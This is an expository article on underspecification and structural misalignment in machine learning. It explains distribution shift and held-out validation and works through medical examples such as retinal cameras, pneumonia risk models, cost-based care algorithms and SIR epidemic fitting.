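# Underspecification and structural misalignment between a model's training setting and its deployment setting

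## How predictors are trained, validated and put to use

Underspecification and structural misalignment are two reasons why a machine-learning model can predict well in testing and badly in use. Both concern the gap between the data developers use to build and check a model and the data it receives afterwards. One example is retinal screening, in which software looks for signs of disease in photographs of the back of the eye. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained classifiers on photographs that Brazilian clinics had taken with a Canon camera, checked them on Canon photographs not used in training, and then ran them on photographs from a Nikon. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier for retinal haemorrhage scored 0.804 on the new Canon photographs and 0.569 on the Nikon ones. The classifier for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage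 caused by diabetes, scored about the same on both (0.940 on Canon, 0.946 on Nikon).

The margins of error for haemorrhage are wide and overlap slightly, so that result is less certain than the fall for hypertensive retinopathy, from 0.864 to 0.690. The Nikon images were also more often of inadequate quality (18.6% against 8.8%), and Tang's data cannot cleanly separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, came closer to isolating the camera's effect because they photographed the same patients at an Indian eye hospital with a desktop and a portable device. Their diabetic retinopathy model was right on 77.8% of the desktop images and 75.9% of the portable ones, a difference well within the margin of error. This fits Tang's result for the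 same disease, and apparently a new camera can make a model much worse at one task with little effect on another.

### Training and risk

The classifiers in both studies were trained by supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule to examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as a specialist's diagnosis. Training produces a predictor, a function f that takes an input and returns a label, a number or a probability. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a pipeline as "the full procedure followed to train and validate a predictor". The pipeline includes the data, the class of models considered, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model), the settings and the rule for choosing among candidates. For each of twelve diagnostic tasks,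 Tang's pipeline tested five kinds of classifier at four image resolutions and kept the combination that did best on Canon validation images.

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and the loss supplies it. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Squared loss, (y − f(x))², suits predictions of a quantity and punishes large misses heavily. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh example:

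R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

P is the training distribution, the population from which the training examples come. The pair (X, Y) is a random draw from that population, and E_P is the average over all such draws. Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate, so a predictor with a risk of 0.08 gets 8% of cases wrong.

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because that would require data on the whole population. Training instead uses the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the available examples. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes how the program goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch to reduce the loss. A neural network often has millions of parameters, most of them weights, which are numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

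The risk R_P(f) depends on the population P, so the same predictor can have a different risk on a different population. If Q is the deployment distribution, the population the predictor is used on, then R_Q(f) is the error its users will experience. The definition of risk does not relate R_Q(f) to R_P(f).

### Held-out validation

A model with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on those examples is weak evidence that it will predict well on new ones. Developers therefore split the data, train on one part and measure the loss on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, and D’Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, credit much of the field's success to it. In many pipelines, developers hold out both a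 validation set, which they use to pick settings, and a test set, which they use only at the end. They keep the two separate because a score used to choose a predictor tends to overstate how well that predictor performs. Held-out validation in the broad sense covers both sets, as long as the data come from P and were not used to fit the weights.

The method assumes that the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples. If this holds, the average loss on the held-out set estimates R_P(f), with an error on the order of one over the square root of the number of held-out examples (Barber, *Evaluating algorithms and model classes*). For a predictor that is wrong 10% of the time, 400 held-out images give the error rate to within about three percentage points, and 10,000 images give it to within about 0.6.

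Training and test sets can fail to be independent simply because they share patients. Two photographs of one patient resemble each other, so a model trained on one and tested on the other can score well partly from memory. Tang avoided this by keeping all of each patient's photographs on the same side of the split, which the original benchmark on the same Brazilian data had not done.

Medical statisticians call the same-population check internal validation, and distinguish it from external validation, which uses people from a different place, period or setting where doctors might use the model (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). In machine learning, "test performance" with no further description nearly always means internal validation.

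A held-out score also applies only to the particular predictor tested. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the performance of a fitted model from the average performance of its algorithm over fresh training sets. The first is easy to estimate with a held-out set. The second is much harder. They proved that if a tester can run the algorithm but not analyse its workings, and makes no assumptions about the data, no test can do much better than chance at certifying a low average risk unless the available data are many times larger than the training set. A good score for one predictor is therefore weak evidence about the next predictor from the same pipeline.

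### Seeds and fine-tuning

Two runs of one pipeline on the same data can differ because training is partly random. A neural network usually starts from random weights and receives its examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. Repeating a run with the same seed, data, code and hardware should in principle produce the same predictor, while changing the seed produces a different one. Luo and Barber write the seed as a second input to the algorithm, next to the data. Developers rarely care which seed they use, so changing it is a good way to probe for underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues changed only the seed in many of their experiments, including one with retinal images from a camera type absent from training.

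Many developers now start with a network already trained on a large general collection of data, rather than with random weights, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set for their task. One of the image models that D'Amour and Heller describe was trained on 300 million pictures before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning involves random choices of its own, so developers can vary the seed at that stage without repeating the expensive first stage.

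Freezing the large network and training only a small classifier on its output takes less compute than training the whole network. Tang did this with RETFound-Green, a network of 22.2 million parameters already trained on 75,000 retinal photographs. The camera effect remained despite that earlier training.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% has the disease. Rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two orderings agree, for example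 whether the predictors that do best on one test also do best on another.

Tang's results for haemorrhage and retinopathy above are AUCs, which depend only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but the model would steer even a woman at extreme risk away from the advanced surgery she needs. They add that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful, because AUC does not account for how harmful each kind of error is.

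### Distribution shift

Researchers call a difference between P and Q distribution shift. Some shift is almost unavoidable in medicine. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of deep learning for diabetic retinopathy screening, reports that retinal datasets differ in camera hardware, how staff take the picture, the age and ethnicity of patients, the share of severe cases and the number of graders per label.

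A joint distribution over inputs and labels splits into factors, p(x)p(y | x) or equally p(y)p(x | y), and the main kinds of shift correspond to changes in one factor while its partner holds still. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets them out compactly, with p for the old distribution and q for the new:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). A new camera is the usual example, on the assumption that the same picture would still warrant the same diagnosis.
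- Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). Severe retinopathy may be more frequent in a specialist hospital than in a village screening programme and look the same in both.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). Two clinics with different grading rules can attach different labels to identical photographs.

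Sources use these terms differently. The retinal review uses "label shift" for a change in grading rules and "prior shift" for a change in frequencies, whereas Dive into Deep Learning uses "label shift" in the sense given here.

Real cases seldom fit just one category. The same textbook describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men, so it collected blood from university students as the healthy group. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. The textbook classifies this as covariate shift, but the relation between input and label also changed. An older man's hormone profile indicated illness in the start-up's sample, but would indicate very little among the men who would take the test.

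Without some assumption about how P and Q relate, developers can do nothing about a shift, even if they know it is coming. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change. Under pure covariate shift, a standard correction weights each training example by the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P. This works only if every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of occurring in training. Images from a camera that the training set never included may well violate that condition.

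Deployment can also change the population. If a lender's model shows that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in trainers default, and the lender acts on this, applicants will soon wear Oxfords and shoes will no longer predict repayment. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found a more ordinary problem in eleven Thai clinics, where the image quality that a retinal screening system required clashed with what nurses could produce with limited resources.

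Predictors can also work well in deployment. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a system that had screened more than 600,000 people, using a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and three makes of camera. The system recognised 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the rest. These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy somewhat, because the sample kept only images on which three ophthalmologists reached consensus and the figures cover only photographs clear enough to grade. The developers had also trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, which brought P closer to Q.

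### Two kinds of failure

In another of Tang's tasks, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, switching cameras lowered one classifier's score and raised another's. Scores measure agreement with the specialists' grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pipeline selected a classifier that scored 0.692 on held-out Canon images but only 0.527 on Nikon images. Another candidate, a support vector machine, scored 0.662 on the Canon images, too close to the first to distinguish given the margins of error, but 0.716 on the Nikon images.

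*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways a well-validated predictor can fail in deployment. One is structural misalignment, where the best predictor for the training distribution is not a good predictor for the deployment distribution. The other is underspecification, where the pipeline could have returned many predictors with practically equal held-out scores but different behaviour in deployment, and nothing in the pipeline favoured one that works there.

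## Structural misalignment: when the best rule for the training data is the wrong rule

Structural misalignment can arise even when training works exactly as intended. Let f_P be the predictor with the lowest risk on the training distribution P, out of all the predictors in the pipeline's class of models. The setting is structurally misaligned if f_P has a high risk on the deployment distribution Q while some other predictor g in the same class has a low one:

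R_P(f_P) < R_P(g), yet R_Q(f_P) is much larger than R_Q(g)

The condition on g rules out cases where the deployment task is too hard for any predictor. For example, if the new photographs are too blurred for anyone to grade, every predictor will do badly. If several predictors tie for the lowest risk on P, the problem is structural only if all of them do badly on Q. In a misaligned setting, a developer can get a good predictor for Q only by accepting a worse held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* traces this conflict to spurious cues, which are features that are associated with the label in the training data but not in some settings that matter in practice.

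### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into two equally common classes using only shape and colour. Shape indicates the right class 75% of the time in training and deployment. Colour indicates the right class 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in deployment. Within each class the two cues are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of pictures in each row below.

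| Colour | Shape | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| right | wrong | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| wrong | right | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The cues conflict in 30% of training pictures, and colour is right in three quarters of those conflicts. The best rule for the training data therefore always follows colour, and is right in 67.5 + 22.5 = 90% of cases. Taking shape into account cannot raise this figure, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two conflict. In deployment, the same rule is right in only 7.5 + 2.5 = 10% of cases. A rule that follows shape is right 75% of the time in both settings, but a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would reject it because it scores 15 points lower.

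The predictor's confidence would not reveal the problem either. When both cues indicate the same class in training, that class is correct 96% of the time (67.5 out of 70), so a well-calibrated predictor assigns it a probability of 96%. In deployment, the predictor assigns the same probability when the cues agree, but it is right only 25% of the time (7.5 out of 30).

Here the relation between input and label, p(y | x), has changed. Covariate shift does not change this relation, so it causes structural misalignment only if the model class is too simple to fit the relation everywhere. In medicine, the relation can change for several reasons.

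### Traces of a doctor's judgement

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink, so a training photograph can show that a doctor was suspicious of the mole. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) measured how ink affected a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it, and cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

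The network correctly classified 84.1% of the harmless moles as harmless without ink, 45.8% with ink, and 97.2% after cropping. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 with ink and fell to 3 after cropping. The lesions were the same throughout, so the ink very likely caused the extra false alarms. Cropping gave better results than the original unmarked pictures, which suggests that other things around the lesions had also caused false alarms. Winkler and colleagues offer the possible explanation that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, but they did not show this.

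If structural misalignment is the explanation, better training would not have removed the problem. A doctor who inks a mole may know things the picture does not show, such as how quickly it has grown. Even a network that read the lesion perfectly would predict the training labels better by also using the ink. In practice, though, the software is supposed to help the doctor make the judgement that the ink reflects.

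### The effect of past treatment

In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this rule to send asthmatics home would withhold the treatment that had lowered their risk.

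The hospital needed to know how often patients would die without admission, but the training data showed how often they died under the care they had received. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so doctors can inspect each score. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care but had not confirmed it.

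An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive. Researchers on the original project had more accurate neural networks but considered them too risky for patients, because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that a model gains accuracy on the test set by making such predictions. Repairing the model would therefore probably lower its test accuracy.

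### Signals that identify the hospital

Hospitals differ in how many of their patients are ill, and their X-rays also differ in ways unrelated to illness. A network can learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from and use that hospital's rate of illness to predict whether the patient is ill. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The labels, which came from radiologists' reports, marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

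The 0.931 is a poor measure of how well the network recognised pneumonia. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, close to the scores of networks trained on each source separately (0.802 and 0.750). Most of the apparent gain probably came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined set. Another network, trained to identify an image's source, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. Some images contained a metal marker placed by the technician, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify its source without a marker.

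To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
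| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates moved apart, the held-out score rose and the score in Indiana appeared to fall. The fall is less certain than the rise, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error for its scores overlap. In the lower two rows, the gap between the last two columns is much too large to be due to chance.

The harm in combining hospitals was that the network's held-out score greatly overstated how well it would perform at a new hospital. Combining them did not necessarily make the network perform worse in new places. In the original comparison, the combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was, if anything, better than the single-source networks' scores of 0.725 and 0.756.

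Building a separate model for each hospital does not fully solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

### A label that stands in for the target

Sometimes the patients and the inputs stay the same, and the misalignment comes from a label that differs from what the model's users want to predict. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of illness.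 Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. They calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This counts as structural misalignment if Q pairs each patient with illness, the outcome the health system cares about. P and Q then contain the same people with different labels. Held-out validation and routine monitoring after launch would both compare the predictions with costs, so both could show excellent results for as long as the software stayed in use. Predicting cost more accurately would only reproduce the gap in spending more closely.

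### Predictions that change the treatment

Using a model can also change the treatment decisions that shaped its training data. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

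A hypothetical example shows why monitoring can miss this. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without. When the hospital treated everyone, 50% of all patients survived and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, only 40% survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap between the two groups' survival rates is wider.

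Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a hospital that treated everyone starts treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms nobody, the model's AUC cannot fall, however many patients the change hurts. Conversely, if a hospital that treated nobody starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, the model's AUC can drop because the drug works.

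Poor calibration after deployment can mean that a model is harming patients or helping them. In the example above, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment, so it is poorly calibrated. Calibration also worsens when a model leads doctors to save patients it predicted would die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decisions, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A well-calibrated model that is useful for choosing treatment will therefore lose its calibration once deployed.

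This case fits the definition of structural misalignment less neatly than the others, since the predictor does well on Q by AUC. It is still the wrong predictor because the hospital needs to know how much each patient would gain from treatment, which it cannot learn from data in which everyone was treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best check is a trial that gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

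The evidence here is theoretical. The proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and simulations support them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, in which a model's poor prognosis keeps patients off a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They may become less likely to survive, and if the technology improves, nobody will notice that it could now save them.

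### Retraining and more data

If structural misalignment causes a failure, retraining the model should reproduce the failure. D'Amour and colleagues point out that every run of the pipeline has the same target, f_P, so predictors trained in the same way should all have the same defect. In the pneumonia project, the defect appeared even in different kinds of models. The rule-based method, logistic regression (which gives each feature a fixed weight) and the additive model of 2015 all learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues were sure that the neural networks had learned it too, although nobody could inspect them to check.

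More data of the same kind would not help. As the sample from a single setting grows, the average training loss approaches R_P, so training approaches the predictor that minimises R_P, including its reliance on spurious cues. Fokoué (2026) makes this argument formally in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. In the colour-and-shape example, extra data make the bad outcome more likely. With 20 training pictures, shape looks like the better cue by luck about 7% of the time, and a developer might choose it. With 100 pictures, this happens well under 1% of the time. Data in which a cue's reliability varies can be more useful, which is why developers train on several environments.

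### When a spurious cue is worth using

Discarding a cue that predicts the label makes predictions worse wherever the cue is stable. If colour were still right 90% of the time in deployment, following shape instead would lower accuracy by 15 points. Colour remains the better cue as long as it is right more than 75% of the time. Similarly, Caruana considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients actually receive, and under that care asthmatics die less often.

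A stricter view is that only the causes of the label are safe to use. Fokoué presents a theorem to this effect, but his proof assumes that any feature with a stable relation to the label must be a cause of it. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a counterexample with two training populations and one deployment population. Ten features cause the label, but a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. They compared three rules:

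| Rule uses | Error in training population 1 | Error in training population 2 | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and an unstable cue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The unstable cue is an almost perfect indicator of the hidden factor in training but pure noise in deployment. The stable effect results from the label, roughly as a symptom results from a disease. It does not cause the label, but the rule that uses it does far better in deployment than the rule restricted to causes.

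The objection is therefore correct about stable cues, but it does not undermine the definition, because a cue is spurious only relative to a particular P and Q. The same feature can be useful to an insurer and dangerous to a doctor. Developers cannot tell which it is from P's data alone, so they also need to know how people will use the predictor.

A network can also rely on the wrong cue and still perform well at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. X-rays of patients with the condition therefore often show a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because this treatment is common everywhere, the network might do well at many hospitals, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who do not have a tube yet.

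## Underspecification: when the data fit many rules equally well

A system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has infinitely many solutions, if it has any, and the equations give no reason to prefer one of them. Training a predictor can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates the dose of a drug from body weight. The right dose is 2 mg per kilogram, and the hospital's records contain two readings of each patient's weight, one from a scale on the ward and one from a scale built into the bed. The program has to learn two coefficients, a and b:

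dose = a × (ward scale) + b × (bed scale)

In the records, the two scales always agree, so the data supply only one equation, a + b = 2, for two unknowns. Any coefficients that satisfy it give the correct dose for every patient, both in the training records and in records held out from them.

Then the bed scale breaks and reads zero. A patient who weighs 70 kg needs 140 mg. A program with a = 2 and b = 0 still prescribes 140 mg, one with a = 1 and b = 1 prescribes 70 mg, and one with a = 0 and b = 2 prescribes nothing. All three had perfect held-out scores. The records fit all three equally well, so something other than the data decided which program the hospital got. This differs from structural misalignment, where a bad rule would have fit the records best.

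### The near-optimal set

According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with practically the same risk on the training distribution P. These predictors form the near-optimal set, F*. If f_P is again the predictor with the lowest risk on P, the set can be written as

F* = {f that the pipeline could return: R_P(f) ≤ R_P(f_P) + ε}

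The margin ε is a difference in risk too small for the developer to care about or to detect with the held-out data.

A large F* is not a problem in itself. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, changes its weights but none of its predictions. The trouble starts when F* contains two predictors f and g that behave differently on the deployment distribution Q:

R_P(f) ≈ R_P(g), yet R_Q(f) is much larger than R_Q(g)

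D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The hospital presumably wanted a program that could handle a broken scale, but nothing in its pipeline checked for this.

The pipeline still has to return one pair of coefficients, and a detail nobody thought about, such as their starting values, can determine which pair. Many pipelines use gradient descent, which changes the coefficients in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Because the two scales agree in every record, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference a − b never changes. A run that starts from a = 0 and b = 0 ends at a = 1 and b = 1. A run that starts from a = 3 and b = 0 ends at a = 2.5 and b = −0.5, and the resulting rule would give the 70 kg patient 175 mg when the bed scale fails. More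 records of the same kind would not change either result.

Some researchers use a narrower definition. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, count only models that differ in their random seed. They trained 1,000 networks on the same financial data, changing only the random starting weights, and studied how much the explanations for a prediction differed between similarly accurate networks. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) likewise measures underspecification by how much scores vary between seeds.

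Varying the seed is convenient but can miss part of the problem. If the dose program always starts from zero, every seed gives a = 1 and b = 1, so retraining it a thousand times would reveal no disagreement. "Could return" therefore has to cover every arbitrary choice in the pipeline, including a fixed starting point that the developer had no reason to pick.

It is harder to say how underspecified a pipeline is. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes finding the largest group of predictors that all have low training and validation risk but each give a different answer on almost every input from outside P, then measuring that group's share of the model class. Taken literally, this is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks the paper considers, because at least two of any three predictors must agree on each input, so no group of three could qualify. The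 definition is more useful as a description of what to look for than as a quantity to calculate.

### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with the SIR model, a standard model of epidemics. It divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), here written as shares that add up to 1:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Their product, R0 = βD, is the number of people one infected person infects at the start of the epidemic.

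Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and a disease with β = 0.7 and D = 2 grows at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per day. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days. If ten people in a city of a million are infected at the start, about 1,000 are infected after 23 days in either case, and the two curves differ by only about 1%.

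The epidemics later diverge. To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 S)

Starting from S ≈ 1 and I ≈ 0, this integrates to

I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R0

Infections stop rising when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens at S = 1/R0. Substituting this value gives the share infected at the peak:

I_peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the same formula, along with an equation for the share of people who ever catch the disease. For the two diseases, the results are:

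| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R0 | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 51% |

In the city of a million, about 300,000 people would be infected at once at the peak in one version and 45,000 in the other. A health service that fitted the model to the first three weeks could get either forecast. Holding out some of those early days to check the fit would not help it choose between them, because both versions predict those days almost equally well.

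D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from the SIR model and used gradient descent to fit β and D to its early infections. They varied only D0, the starting value of D. The fitted curves matched the early data about equally well but gave widely different forecasts. The fitted parameters depended largely on where the search started, much as in the dose example. Drawing D0 from a different range also changed the spread of the forecasts, so even the apparent uncertainty depended on an arbitrary choice.

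The early data do contain weak evidence about which parameters are right, because S falls slightly below 1 as people become infected, and it falls faster for the two-day disease. With perfect measurements, this would be enough to identify both parameters. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 noisy versions of an epidemic with R0 = 3 in a population of 10 million and fitted the model to each. The estimates lay close to a line on which β − 1/D is constant, but R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. By the formula above, that corresponds to peaks between 13% and 48% of the population. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, and was chosen for illustration. However, the data ran until more than half the population had been infected, far longer than a health service could wait.

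The same ambiguity arose in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. People can catch Ebola from dead bodies as well as from living patients. In *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, Weitz and Dushoff (2014) fitted models to case counts from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, varying the proportion of infections that came from the dead. Several proportions fitted each country's data equally well, but they implied different values of R0 and different benefits from safer burials. Models that left out infection from the dead tended to underestimate R0.

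Case counts could not determine the proportions, but other evidence narrowed the range. Weitz and Dushoff cite contact tracing of 701 Ebola patients, of whom 67 reported contact only with people who had died of the disease and another 148 reported contact with both dead and living cases. This suggests that the dead caused about 10% to 30% of infections, though the true figure could fall outside that range if one body infected many people at a funeral. D'Amour and colleagues similarly note that serious epidemic models rely on outside evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

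### The random-feature model

With only two unknowns, an expert can see what is missing. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, which makes the ambiguity much harder to inspect. D'Amour and colleagues therefore analysed a simplified network, the random-feature model, for which they could work out the consequences mathematically. It takes an input x made up of d numbers and predicts

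f_W(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + θ₂σ(w₂·x) + … + θ_Nσ(w_N·x)

Each w is a random direction fixed before training, and W stands for all N of them. The product w·x measures how far the input points in that direction, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the weights θ, so the model is a one-hidden-layer network whose first set of connections stays random.

Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations for N unknown weights. When N is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The pipeline selects the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent also reaches this solution if it starts from zero. In the dose example, the minimum-norm solution is a = 1 and b = 1, because 1² + 1² = 2, whereas a = 2 and b = 0 gives 4.

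This rule picks one set of weights for each W, but W is arbitrary. A different seed gives different random directions, and so a different predictor. D'Amour and colleagues showed that when d, n and N are very large and in fixed proportion, every typical draw of W gives practically the same risk on P, so held-out validation cannot distinguish the resulting predictors, however large the test set.

D'Amour and colleagues found that two independently drawn models make nearly orthogonal errors, meaning that one model's mistakes are almost unrelated to the other's. They then constructed a deployment distribution by adding the same small vector to every input, choosing its direction to increase one model's risk as much as possible. That model's risk roughly tripled, while the risk of an independently drawn model barely rose.

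A simplified version with purely linear errors shows how this is possible. Suppose one model's error on an input x is e·x, for some fixed vector e. If inputs have length √d and point in random directions, the average squared error on P is |e|². Now move every input a distance s in the direction of e. The error becomes e·x + s|e|, and its average square is

|e|²(1 + s²)

With s = √2, or about 1.4, the risk triples. If each input consists of 10,000 numbers, its length is 100, so the shift is 1.4% of that length. The risk of a second model whose error vector is perpendicular to e is unchanged. If the two error vectors were at an angle φ, the second model's risk would be multiplied by 1 + s² cos² φ, so it would rise little if the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

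The result proves that predictors from the same pipeline can have equal risk on P and very unequal risk elsewhere, but it gives little idea of how often this happens. Constructing the damaging shift requires knowing the model's errors, and in the linear version a shift of the same size in a random direction would raise the risk by only about 0.02% on average. Real changes, such as a new camera, are neither aimed at a particular model nor random.

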